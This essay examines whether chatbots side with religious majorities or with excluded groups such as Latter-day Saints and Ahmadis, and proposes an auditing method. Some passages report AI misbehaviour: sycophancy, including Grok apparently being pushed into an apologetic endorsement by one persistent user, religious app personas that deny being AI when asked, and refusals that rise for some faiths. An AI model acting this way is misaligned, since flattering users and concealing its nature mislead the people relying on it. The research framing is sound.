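# Whether chatbots side with religious majorities or with the minorities they exclude

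## Religious groups whose membership is disputed

Latter-day Saints, also known as Mormons, belong to a church that Joseph Smith founded in New York State in 1830. They call themselves Christians, but many other churches deny that they are. If someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, it might answer, "Yes. Latter-day Saints worship Jesus Christ as the Son of God and the saviour of the world, so they are Christians." Or it might answer, "No. Latter-day Saints reject the Trinity, which the Christian churches have confessed since the fourth century, so theirs is a separate religion." Both answers are invented examples, and both describe Latter-day Saint belief correctly, but they differ on what a group must believe to be called Christian and who decides this.

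A *membership question* is whether a group, or a person in it, belongs to a named religion. It becomes contentious when a church, council, court or state (an *excluding body*) rejects the group's own statement of which religion it belongs to (its *self-identification*). Excluding bodies usually judge who belongs by *majority orthodoxy*, the teaching of the bodies that represent most of a religion's adherents.

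Bishops, rabbis, judges and census officials have answered membership questions for centuries, each on behalf of one church, community or state. A general-purpose chatbot answers them for Catholics, Latter-day Saints, Sunni Muslims, Ahmadis and atheists alike, often without knowing which of these is asking. This makes it worth studying which side chatbots take and whether they treat similar cases the same way. Developers of a model that serves people of all faiths must also decide what it should do by default, when neither the user nor the company running the product has specified a standpoint.

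### The disputed cases

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints says in *Are "Mormons" Christian?* (2016) that its members "unequivocally affirm themselves to be Christians". The essay also quotes Joseph Smith calling everything else in the religion an appendage to the testimony that Christ died and rose again. The difficulty is what the church teaches about God. Its *Christianity Following Jesus in Word and Deed* states that Father, Son and Holy Ghost are one in will and purpose but are not literally one being. It also mentions living apostles and prophets and a canon of scripture that includes the Book of Mormon. A church statement for the Philippines describes three distinct personages and adds that the church Christ established lost its priestly authority over time, so God called Joseph Smith to re-establish it.

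The Trinity, by contrast, is the teaching that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are three persons in one God. Bishops wrote it into the Nicene Creed in 325 and expanded the creed in 381; the Council of Chalcedon added in 451 that Christ is one person with a divine and a human nature. Catholics, Eastern Orthodox and most Protestants accept all of this. Latter-day Saints reply that a test built on the creeds makes being a Christian depend on documents that people composed centuries after the New Testament. (Even among the older churches the creeds do not work as a simple checklist. The Coptic and Armenian churches reject Chalcedon's wording, and hardly anyone denies that they are Christian.)

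The Catholic Church's best-known ruling on the subject, which people often read too broadly, concerns only whether Latter-day Saint baptism is valid. In June 2001 the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, answered "Negative" in its *Response to a 'Dubium' on the validity of baptism*, which Pope John Paul II approved. The Latter-day Saint rite names the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, but according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Vatican ruling on Mormon baptism clarifies Catholic practice*, Latter-day Saint beliefs about the three differ so much from Catholic and mainline Christian belief that the Vatican could not regard the rite as Christian baptism. Latter-day Saints believe, for instance, that Jesus and the Holy Spirit are children of the Father and a Heavenly Mother.

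In *The Question of the Validity of Baptism* (2001), the Jesuit theologian Luis Ladaria explained the Catholic Church's ruling that Latter-day Saint baptisms are invalid. He acknowledged that the Church had not previously questioned these baptisms, and that doctrinal errors do not usually invalidate a baptism. The version of his article printed in L'Osservatore Romano (2001) ends with the caution that the ruling answers a particular question and does not judge the Latter-day Saint church's members. A chatbot that reports "the Catholic Church has ruled that Mormons are not Christians" therefore overstates the ruling. A Catholic could still argue that Mormons are not Christians, since Catholic teaching holds that baptism is what makes a person a Christian. The Latter-day Saint church, for its part, baptises converts already baptised in other churches.

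Some evangelical critics draw the line elsewhere. The Institute for Religious Research's *Is Mormonism Christian?* appears to concede that Latter-day Saints are Christians in the sense that any group professing faith in Christ is part of the world religion. It sets that sense aside and asks whether theirs is an *authentic* form of Christianity, one that teaches the essential truths of the gospel. The constructed "no" above is therefore harsher on the sociological point than this evangelical critique.

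Like the Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses call themselves Christians and reject the Trinity, though the two groups' theologies are very different. The movement grew out of Bible study groups that Charles Taze Russell led in Pennsylvania in the 1870s. Witnesses believe that only Jehovah, the Father, is almighty God, that Jesus is his Son and the first being he created, and that the holy spirit is God's active force, not a person. The first verse of John's gospel includes "the Word was God" in most English Bibles, but "the Word was a god" in theirs. The bishops at Nicaea wrote their creed against Arius, an Alexandrian priest who taught that God had made the Son, which is close to what the Witnesses believe. Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant bodies commonly place them outside Christianity for this reason. The World Council of Churches admits only churches that confess Jesus Christ "as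 God and Saviour", though this is a condition of membership and was never meant to define Christianity. The Witnesses, in turn, believe that they have restored first-century Christianity and that the other churches have abandoned it.

Whether Ahmadis are Muslims is disputed because of the doctrine that Muhammad was the final prophet. Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded the Ahmadiyya movement in British-ruled Punjab in 1889, claimed to be the messiah and the mahdi, the guided leader whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. Ahmadis recite the same declaration of faith as other Muslims, read the same Quran and pray the same five daily prayers. The larger of their two branches holds that Ahmad was also a prophet, subordinate to Muhammad and bringing no new law. Sunni and Shia scholars cite a verse of the Quran (33:40) that calls Muhammad the "Seal of the Prophets", which they take to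 mean that no prophet of any kind can come after him. The larger branch accepts the verse but reads the seal as a mark of supremacy, which leaves room for a later prophet who follows Muhammad's law. The Muslim World League, an organisation based in Mecca, declared the movement outside Islam in 1974, and Pakistan wrote the exclusion into its constitution the same year. The smaller Lahore branch regards Ahmad as a reformer and agrees that prophethood ended with Muhammad, but bodies that exclude Ahmadis have generally excluded both branches.

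Messianic Jews believe that Jesus, whom they call Yeshua, is the messiah promised to Israel, and most also believe that he is divine. The modern movement took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Its congregations keep the Sabbath on Saturday and celebrate the Jewish festivals, and their members describe their faith as a form of Judaism. Orthodox, Conservative and Reform authorities agree that it is a form of Christianity. Israel's Supreme Court has also refused to count Messianic Jews as Jews for the purposes of the right to immigrate. Unlike "Christian" and "Muslim", "Jewish" refers to a people as well as a religion. Traditional Jewish law treats the child of a Jewish mother as a Jew for life, whatever that child comes to believe. A rabbi can therefore hold that a Messianic believer is a Jew but does not practise Judaism. Many people in Messianic congregations have no Jewish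 ancestry, and the same rabbi would say that they are not Jews and do not practise Judaism.

The Lingayats of southern India are in the opposite position, since they are widely counted as Hindus but many of them want recognition as a separate religion. Lingayats trace their tradition to Basava, a twelfth-century poet and royal minister in what is now the state of Karnataka. They worship Shiva in the form of a small emblem (the *ishtalinga*) that each of them wears on the body. Basava and his circle rejected temple ritual, caste rank and the authority of the Vedas, the scriptures that many Hindus treat as foundational, and Lingayats who seek separate recognition base their case on that rejection. Hindu organisations regard the tradition as a devotional movement within Hinduism, and the Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 names Lingayats among the people it treats as Hindus. Karnataka's government recommended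 separate recognition in 2018, but the national government did not grant it. Lingayats also disagree among themselves, and many who prefer the name Virashaiva consider themselves Hindus. A chatbot meant to follow "the group's own claim" would therefore first have to choose between competing claims.

A chatbot that says Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, Ahmadis and Messianic Jews belong to the religions they claim might be following each group's self-identification, or it might simply tend to include people. Both explanations predict the same answers in those four cases, but they predict different answers about Lingayats who want separation from Hinduism. A chatbot that follows self-identification would say these Lingayats are not Hindus, while one that tends to include people would say they are.

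### How a chatbot comes to its answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The text about Latter-day Saints probably includes the church's own essays, evangelical pamphlets, encyclopaedia articles and many forum arguments, and the model learns which continuations tend to follow which questions. In *post-training*, the developers then give the model example answers to imitate, have people or other programs rate its attempts, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A company that builds a product on the finished model (the *operator*) can add standing instructions, which users normally do not see, and can choose the sources the product draws on. The same question can still get different answers on different runs, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next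 word and the software picks among them partly at random. If a model answered the Latter-day Saint question with a plain "yes" in seven runs out of ten and with something else in the other three, two people who each asked once would get different kinds of answer 42% of the time. A single screenshot would therefore be poor evidence of what the model usually does.

Operators of religious products use their freedom in different ways. Text With Jesus is an app in which users exchange messages with biblical figures. It was running on OpenAI's GPT-5 when Dawn described it, and its virtual Jesus and Moses did not admit to being AI when asked directly. The man behind the app said GPT-5 followed instructions and stayed in character better than earlier versions. AdventAI, a Seventh-day Adventist system, draws on a library of more than 1,100 books, including the writings of the church's co-founder Ellen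 White, and gives its sources with each answer, according to lifePR's *70 Millionen Anfragen mit Glaubensbezug pro Woche auf ChatGPT*, a German press release. Either kind of product would probably handle a membership question differently from the bare model underneath it.

A model can also draw religious boundaries that nobody deliberately wrote down, even when its task isn't to classify religions. *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect*, a 2023 article in Religion Dispatches, gives an early, informal example. It reports that ChatGPT would tell jokes about Krishna, Vishnu, Shiva and Zeus but declined to tell them about Jesus, Allah or Muhammad, saying that such jokes might hurt religious feelings. The article attributes the difference to bias in the training text and in the developers' constraints, and concludes that ChatGPT was in effect treating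 Hindu gods as mythology. The evidence is one person's trials on a system that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the explanation is the writer's guess.

### How much people ask chatbots about religion

ChatGPT received more than 70 million religion-related requests a week from September 2025 to September 2026, according to an OpenAI analysis published on 8 October 2026 and summarised in RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that about 45% of the requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

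OpenAI says in the same analysis that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth. It also sorted the requests by purpose. Around 22 million a week were for help in studying religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The analysis does not count membership questions, which could be very rare and still numerous. If they made up one in ten thousand religion-related requests, ChatGPT would receive about 7,000 of them a week, though that proportion is only illustrative.

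These are a company's figures about its own product, and they count requests, so one devoted user can account for many of them. A poll gives a rough independent estimate of how many people are involved in the United States. Ipsos questioned 1,011 American adults in August 2026 for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026). Of the 61% who had used an AI tool, 15% had used one to study scripture, 13% to generate prayers and 11% to seek spiritual guidance. Nearly seven in ten of the AI users said they would never use AI for religious or spiritual guidance. The subgroups are small (11% of the AI users is fewer than 70 people), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

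RELEVANT observes that the typical request sounds more like a church study group than a debate about God's existence. If that is right, few users will ask whether a particular group belongs to a religion, but membership can matter to a request that never mentions it. Brent Hill, a retired audiologist near Dallas whom NPR interviewed, had asked AI for the various Christian views of the end times. Jehovah's Witnesses teach extensively about the end times, and any answer to Hill's request either lists their view among the Christian ones or leaves it out.

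## What the question asks and when an answer takes a side

### Three readings of the question

"Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" can be read in three ways. The *descriptive* question is whether the group belongs to the Christian family of religions by its history and practice, which is what a census official would normally mean. The *doctrinal* question is whether the group holds the beliefs that a given church requires of Christians, so the answer depends on the church. The *legal or communal* question is whether a recognised authority, such as a court or a bishop, accepts the group as Christian, and authorities differ.

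*Are Mormons Christians?* (1998), from the Latter-day Saint youth magazine New Era, bases the case for a descriptive yes on Webster's dictionary. The most common sense of "Christian" there is a person who believes, or professes to believe, in Jesus Christ and the truth as he taught it. The next is a member of a group that professes Christian doctrine. Latter-day Saints fit both. Because the first definition includes anyone who "professes" belief, a reader can apply it without first deciding what truth Jesus taught. The article says that critics must invent a special definition, "only those who believe as I do", to exclude Latter-day Saints.

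Critics can contest the descriptive answer too. LDS365, an unofficial Latter-day Saint site, lists the three most common reasons given for excluding Latter-day Saints from Christianity: they reject the later creeds, their church does not descend from the older churches, and they have scriptures besides the Bible. The second reason is historical, and a historian could ask whether Latter-day Saints have become a separate religion, as Christianity did after beginning among Jews and adding scriptures to theirs. The parallel is imperfect, because Latter-day Saints still call themselves Christians, whereas most early Christians eventually stopped calling themselves Jews. Even so, answering yes on descriptive grounds involves some judgement about which similarities matter.

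On the doctrinal reading, the answer is no if the test is the Nicene Creed. On the communal reading, the Catholic Church answered a narrower question in 2001, when it ruled that Latter-day Saint baptism is not valid. According to Navarrete's *Response of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith* (2001), Catholic practice on the matter was neither clear nor uniform before that ruling. A Latter-day Saint who wanted to become a Catholic could therefore have been given different answers in 1995 and 2002, although the beliefs the ruling was based on had not changed.

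The answer also depends on how the question is read for other groups. Lahore Ahmadis would pass a doctrinal test on the finality of prophethood, but the wider Muslim community would still not count them as Muslims. Lingayats are legally Hindus even though their founders rejected the Vedas.

Some people will also take the question of whether Mormons are Christians to be about salvation. The Institute for Religious Research says it cannot answer whether individual Mormons are saved. A chatbot's reply of "No, they are not Christians" might mean only that Latter-day Saints reject the creeds, but a worried user could easily take it to mean that they are not saved.

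### A fact, a word or a standard

The two sides largely agree on what Latter-day Saints believe. Mormon Newsroom, the church's press site, quotes the apostle Jeffrey R. Holland as granting that his church's view of the Godhead "breaks with post–New Testament Christian history". He also said that this view returns to what Jesus himself taught. The older churches disagree, because they believe that their creeds state what the New Testament teaches. The two sides therefore disagree about some facts concerning God and the first Christians, which a chatbot can't settle.

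Much of the remaining dispute seems to be about what the word "Christian" means. Another Mormon Newsroom page says that some people use it to mean "creedal Christian", someone who subscribes to the later creeds. If everyone used two more specific terms instead, nearly all the parties could agree that Latter-day Saints profess faith in Christ and are not creedal Christians. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints quotes Richard Mouw, president of the evangelical Fuller Seminary, as saying that the two sides have "talked past each other".

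But even if both sides accepted the longer terms, they would probably still argue about who may use the short one. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) tried to explain why such arguments persist and why they need not be foolish. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. At any moment some team has the most supporters, and everybody can admit that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own team the champions because they think it plays better.

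Gallie gives five conditions that define an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit people with a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. The achievement must also be open to changes that nobody can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish such concepts from confused ones. Every party must accept the authority of an original model (the *exemplar*), and competition between the parties must plausibly help to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement. His examples are art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, and he thinks religion fits best.

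Latter-day Saints and their critics fit Gallie's account reasonably well. Both take Jesus and his first followers as the exemplar. Catholics give great weight to an unbroken church and its creeds, evangelicals to the gospel as they read it in the Bible, and Latter-day Saints to an authority they believe God restored through Joseph Smith. The majority churches correspond to Gallie's "effective champions". A Latter-day Saint can accept that most Christians belong to churches that confess the Trinity without conceding that those churches have an exclusive right to the word "Christian". Gallie's account doesn't show that the minority is right either. He says that no general principle can decide which team plays best, but he insists that evidence and argument can still give a wavering supporter good reason to change sides.

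Applying Gallie's account here raises two difficulties. First, his main religious illustration is "a Christian life", which is a term of praise, and "Christian" on a census form is not. His account therefore fits the doctrinal reading, on which critics ask whether a group's Christianity is authentic, better than the descriptive one. Second, Gallie himself raises the objection that the teams may be mistaken in thinking they are all playing the same game, in which case one word hides two concepts. A body that excludes a group can make the same objection. The Vatican reasoned this way when it held that Latter-day Saint baptism used the same names but was not the same rite.

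Even if the parties use the word for two different concepts, they may still disagree about something real. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, the American philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013) discuss a radio argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. One speaker used "athlete" for animals as well as people and the other used it only for people, so each said something true in his own sense of the word. On their analysis, the speakers disagreed about how to use "athlete", probably because they differed over whether a horse deserves that recognition. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which each speaker promotes his own use of a word by using it that way.

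How a speaker defines a word can matter a great deal. Plunkett and Sundell discuss a dispute over whether waterboarding is "torture". A speaker who uses a definition that excludes waterboarding also conveys that this definition suits a moral or legal discussion. In Pakistan, whether the state calls an Ahmadi "Muslim" is a constitutional matter.

Other philosophers doubt that this explains value disputes in general. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiation over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on the social role it already has. His objection has some force here. A Catholic who says that Latter-day Saints are not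 Christians would probably appeal to what Christianity is rather than to the social effects of the label. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that their analysis is a strong candidate in any given area, which leaves room for such cases. A study of chatbots doesn't need to settle this argument, since on all these views people can agree about what a group believes and still disagree about whether it deserves the name.

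The parties disagree partly about theological fact and partly about a word, but mostly, at least on the doctrinal reading, about the standard for applying that word.

### When an answer takes a side

Plunkett and Sundell also distinguish between reporting a standard for a word and setting one, which helps in sorting chatbot answers. When someone at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and a local points to the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall," the local is reporting a standard. Two cooks who have tasted the same chilli and argue about whether it is "spicy" have no standard yet. They are setting one, which will decide whether they add more spice.

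A chatbot can use religious names to report a standard or to apply one. "The Catholic Church does not accept Latter-day Saint baptism" is an *attribution* because it reports the standard of a named body. "Latter-day Saints are not Christians", in the model's own voice, is a *verdict* because it applies a standard. A model shows *deference* when it lets one party's claim decide its own answer. That party can be the group or the bodies that exclude it. A model that only reports their claims defers to neither.

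The table shows four illustrative answers to the question "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" None comes from a real model.

| Constructed answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "Yes. Ahmadis are Muslims who follow the teachings of Mirza Ghulam Ahmad." | Sides with the group |
| "No. Ahmadis broke with Islam over the finality of prophethood and form a separate religion." | Sides with the excluders |
| "Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims. Most Sunni and Shia authorities regard them as non-Muslims, and so does Pakistan's constitution." | Attributes both views |
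| "I'm not able to say who is or isn't a Muslim. You could ask a religious scholar." | Declines |

The codes show which party an answer sides with, not whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If the question is whether Lingayats are Hindus, and the group under study is the Lingayats who want separate recognition, "No" sides with the group. Researchers need to write down in advance whose claim counts as the group's, or the coding will be inconsistent across cases.

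A code also describes an answer without giving the reason for it. A model might classify Ahmadis as Muslims because Ahmadis say they are, because it applied a dictionary definition, or because it tends to include everyone. Only the first is deference in the strict sense, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which reason applied.

A model may also answer as it does because it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims, a sycophantic model would say yes to an Ahmadi and no to a user who calls Ahmadis heretics, while a model that defers to how Ahmadis describe themselves would say yes to both. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), a test of the advice chatbots give religious believers, cites earlier findings that models trained on human ratings repeat the answers users prefer and often abandon correct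 answers when challenged. A study whose prompts never mention the user's faith can miss this behaviour.

Declining and attributing are both neutral between the parties, but they are worth counting separately. Attributing, the third answer in the table, gives the user the main positions and who holds them, while declining, the fourth, gives almost nothing. If a model attributes when the question concerns Latter-day Saints and declines when it concerns Ahmadis, it has treated the two groups differently without siding against either. This is plausible because *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) mentions earlier work in which refusals rose sharply for Judaism and Islam.

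Real answers will often be less clear-cut than the four in the table. One that begins "Yes" and later mentions that many churches disagree still sides with the group, because it answers the question in its own voice. "Scholars of religion usually classify them as Christian, though most churches that accept the Nicene Creed do not" is an attribution. An answer that says only "by history, yes; by the creed, no" is harder to classify. It gives two verdicts, but each names its standard, and neither says without qualification that the group is or isn't Christian. It seems fairest to code such answers with the attributions and record how often they occur.

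Loaded wording causes more trouble. "The group claims to be Christian" is a true attribution, but it also suggests that the claim is doubtful, especially if the model would write "Baptists are Christians" without attribution. Plunkett and Sundell give a similar example with "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom." On a common theory of number words, this is literally true, because there are two protons and therefore at least one, but a listener will take it to mean exactly one, which is false. Coders who look only at literal content would miss the equivalent in a chatbot's answer. They could check whether the model uses the same verb for both parties. "Latter-day Saints say they are Christians, and the Catholic Church says their baptism is invalid" treats them alike, whereas "Latter-day Saints claim to be Christians, but the Church teaches otherwise" does not. Coders could mark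 such phrasing in a second column, so that readers can see the results with and without it.

A chatbot can also take a side when nobody has asked it a membership question. This is *classification in passing*, and the radio argument about Secretariat was an example because it began with a list. Suppose a user asks for the names of Muslim scientists who have won a Nobel Prize. The model must include or leave out Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist who shared the 1979 prize and was an Ahmadi. In a translation, it might turn "Ahmadi Muslims" into a phrase that means only "Ahmadis". *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used both implicit and explicit prompts to see which religions models assigned to people. A study of membership questions also needs both, because a model may attribute views carefully when asked directly but include or exclude people without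 comment when it writes a list.

An omission from a list is weak evidence on its own. A short list of Christian churches might leave out the Latter-day Saints only because it is short. The omission is stronger evidence if the model regularly names churches of similar size whose Christianity nobody disputes.

### A simple index

Once coders have sorted the answers, a single number can show which way a model leans on one group. Let *S* be the number of answers that side with the group, *M* the number that side with the excluders and *N* the number of all answers, including those that attribute or decline. Then

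*D* = (*S* − *M*) / *N*

The index is 1 if every answer sides with the group and −1 if every answer sides with the excluders.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about group A, and 70 answers side with the group, 10 with the excluders and 20 with neither, so *D* = (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.60. It also answers 100 questions about group B, and 15 answers side with the group, 65 with the excluders and 20 with neither, so *D* = (15 − 65) / 100 = −0.50. The model favours group A's claim and rejects group B's, with a gap of 1.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average of the two scores is 0.05, which on its own would make the model look almost perfectly balanced.

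The solution is to report *D* for each group and never to average values with opposite signs. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice about changing religion, builds this precaution into its measure of asymmetry. For each religion, it takes the difference between how warmly a model responds to joining and to leaving, ignoring the sign, and then averages these differences. For the example above, this gives (0.60 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.55, which at least shows that there is an asymmetry.

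*D* also loses information within a single group. A model that sides with the group 50 times and with the excluders 50 times scores 0, as does a model that attributes both views all 100 times, although the first would give many pairs of users contradictory verdicts and the second would give none. The four counts should therefore appear next to the index, with attributions and refusals listed separately.

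*D* also varies by chance. If the answers are independent, its standard error is the square root of ((*S* + *M*) / *N* − *D*²) / *N*. This is about 0.07 for group A, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.13. Group B's margin is about ±0.15. The gap of 1.10 between the groups has a margin of about ±0.20, so chance could not plausibly explain it. With ten answers per group instead of a hundred, group A's margin would be about ±0.41, and smaller gaps than this one would be very hard to tell from noise.

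### What an audit must vary

An audit of the default has to begin with a model given no user profile, earlier conversation or special instructions. Israelsen and colleagues began this way. The auditor should then change one thing at a time.

The wording of a prompt can change which question the model is answering. "Is Mormonism a branch of Christianity?" leans towards the descriptive reading and "Are Mormons true Christians?" towards the doctrinal one, so different answers to the two might be reasonable. "Why aren't Mormons Christians?" assumes the excluders' view. The choice of name also matters, since "Qadiani", a common word for Ahmadis among their opponents, is one that Ahmadis regard as an insult. The important comparison is between groups on the same template. Israelsen and colleagues checked whether prompts with "I've decided" gave different results from prompts with "feeling drawn",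 and the overall patterns held. An audit of membership questions needs the same kind of check before readers give its figures much weight.

The language of a question can carry a standpoint. A question about Ahmadis in Urdu suggests a user from Pakistan or India, and the model's Urdu training text may differ sharply from the English. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes a study that had models stage debates in Arabic, English and Russian between followers of different religions. Auditors who test membership questions in several languages should have native speakers check the translations, because a translator must choose between a group's own name for itself and the name its neighbours use.

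Varying **the user's stated faith** can distinguish sycophancy from a steady lean. Kadous and colleagues add one line telling the model that the user is a practising member of a given tradition, then compare the result with the same conversation without that line. For membership questions, the useful versions are a user who states no faith, a member of the group and a member of a body that excludes it. If *D* for the Latter-day Saints were 0.9 with a Latter-day Saint user and −0.7 with an evangelical one (invented figures again), the model would be following its users. That might be sycophancy, or the developers might have intended it, and an auditor could not tell which from the answers alone. Kadous and colleagues also have the user push back once and score the conversation before and after. An audit could do the same, since a model that at first attributes each view to those who hold it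 may give a verdict when the user replies, "Yes, but are they really?"

**Repeated runs** are necessary because the same question can get different answers. Varied wording is necessary too, because a hundred runs of one sentence give a precise figure for that sentence but little evidence about other wordings. Kadous and colleagues account for this in their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, with all their answers, instead of treating every answer as separate evidence. The margins in the index example would also be wider if the hundred answers came from only five wordings.

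With thousands of answers, another model will probably do the coding, and people need to check its work. Israelsen and colleagues had six people rate 28 answers, and their ratings closely matched those of the judge model, GPT 5.4, except on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they differed by 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. The gap came from answers that encouraged the user to combine two faiths, which the raters and the judge understood differently. Loaded wording could cause similar disagreement here. It would help to have coders from both the group and the bodies that exclude it, since a phrase that sounds neutral to one may sound loaded to the other.

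The last thing to vary is whether the question is about **the group or an individual**. Some excluders treat these separately. The Institute for Religious Research says on its resource page, *Are Mormons (Latter-day Saints) Christians?*, that it does not try to judge each individual Latter-day Saint and would rather ask whether the church is a sound form of Christianity. (The page also links to an article on why the institute does not consider members of the church to be "Christians", so the separation is not complete.) A chatbot might deny that the church is Christian but say yes when a user asks whether a Latter-day Saint colleague is a Christian. Asking only one of these questions would mislead auditors.

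Five groups, six wordings, four languages, three versions of the user, two forms of the question (group and individual), and ten runs of each combination come to 7,200 answers per model. That is manageable, since Kadous and colleagues collected 9,990 two-round conversations from each of five models.

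## What models have been observed to do

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published results from repeatedly asking current models, in fixed wording, whether Latter-day Saints or Jehovah's Witnesses are Christian, or the equivalent question about Ahmadis, Messianic Jews or Lingayats. Researchers have compared how chatbots treat different religions, and some included Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses. The direct evidence consists of two answers that users complained about in public, and neither is a straightforward reply to a question about whether one of these groups belongs to the larger religion.

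The remaining evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from Israelsen and colleagues' study of conversion advice, which measures how encouraging a model's advice is, not whether the model treats a group as part of the religion.

### Two answers that drew complaints

On 23 May 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the US Congress, called herself "an imperfect sinner saved by grace and faith in Jesus" in a post on X, according to AlterNet's *'Fake news and propaganda'*. Another user asked Grok, the chatbot run on X by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether Greene was "really a Christian". A partisan blog, PoliticalArena, gives the fullest text of the reply in *An X user on one of Marjorie Taylor Greene’s threads asked Grok*. Grok answered that Greene identifies as a Christian, that critics including religious leaders think her actions contradict Christian values of love and unity,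 and that supporters may see her positions as driven by faith. It added that whether she is "really" a Christian is subjective and depends on personal and theological views.

The reply attributed these views to other people, but Greene read it as Grok's own judgement. "The judgement seat belongs to GOD, not you a non-human AI platform," she wrote. The Daily Beast's *MTG Feuds With Musk’s AI Bot for Doubting Her Christian Values*, the first report of the quarrel, described the reply in much the same way. The wording gave some support to her reading, because Grok listed the critics' grounds, including her defence of the events of 6 January 2021 and her support for conspiracy theories such as QAnon, but gave her supporters one short sentence and no grounds. A coder checking for loaded phrasing would probably have flagged the reply.

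The case is weak evidence about how chatbots treat excluded groups. Greene grew up Catholic and attends an evangelical megachurch, and hardly anyone disputes that both kinds of church are Christian. Her critics were judging her conduct, which is close to Gallie's use of "a Christian life" as a term of praise. A Latter-day Saint whose conduct nobody criticised would still fail a test based on the Nicene Creed, and Grok might have answered quite differently if asked whether that person was Christian.

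Grok's answer about Greene is also a single reply, from a version that xAI has since replaced. AlterNet mentions that Grok had recently been bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and that Grok attributed this to an instruction. Grok's account of its own instructions isn't reliable evidence, but standing instructions could have affected the answer about Greene too.

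The blog's author then argued with Grok at length, pointing out that Greene had publicly rejected QAnon and that Jesus spoke divisively when he confronted falsehood. Grok eventually wrote Greene a letter of apology, in which it withdrew the critics' point about love and unity as a misrepresentation of Christian values and concluded that her faith fits "a plausible interpretation of Christian principles". PoliticalArena prints the letter but only summarises most of the conversation, and nobody seems to have verified either. If the account is genuine, one determined user moved the model from reporting both sides to something close to an endorsement. A test with a second round of pushback, like the one by Kadous and colleagues, would detect this kind of shift. The blog doesn't show whether a user who thought Greene was not a Christian could have pushed Grok just as far the other way.

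The second answer involves Ahmadis and may be an example of classification in passing. In May 2026, a user of Ask Ghamidi, an online forum for questions about Islam, complained about the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. *Clarification Request Regarding Current Caliph/Leader Of The Muslim World* (Ahmad, 2026) gives the search phrase as "current caliph of worldwide muslim community" and quotes a summary that names Mirza Masroor Ahmad as "supreme head (Caliph) of the worldwide Ahmadiyya Muslim Community". The user objected that this puts one group's framing first without making its scope clear.

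Nothing in the quoted summary is false, since Masroor Ahmad does lead that organisation, but the search was for the leader of Muslims worldwide, and most Muslims do not recognise him as theirs. Even so, the result is weak evidence that the summary sides with the Ahmadis. "Muslim" is part of the organisation's official name, and using a name need not endorse what it implies. A writer can use the full name of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints without accepting that it is Christ's church. The search phrase is also nearly identical to the organisation's name, which may be enough to explain the result. A better test would be to ask for a list of present-day Muslim leaders and see whether he appears on it. The post is one person's unverified quotation and had received no replies.

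### Advice about joining and leaving a religion

The conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues is much larger and better controlled. In each prompt, an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion for life felt drawn towards another and asked for the model's thoughts. The researchers tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions on 20 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. GPT 5.4 then scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

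Each model gave 13 answers about joining each religion and 13 about leaving it. Judged by the gap between the averages for joining and leaving, all 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The models were not unanimous about any other religion. Averaged across models, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism also did well, and atheism and agnosticism did badly. The differences were mostly in tone and emphasis, and Israelsen and colleagues found no model actively advocating religious change.

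They report that models were 58% more likely to encourage leaving the Witnesses than leaving Catholicism, and 67% less likely to encourage joining them. These percentages come from odds ratios, so they can sound larger than they are. Suppose a model encouraged leaving Catholicism half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. Odds 58% higher would be 1.58 to 1, so it would encourage leaving the Witnesses about 61% of the time. If it also encouraged joining Catholicism half the time, odds 67% lower would mean it encouraged joining the Witnesses about 25% of the time. The gap is therefore larger for joining than for leaving.

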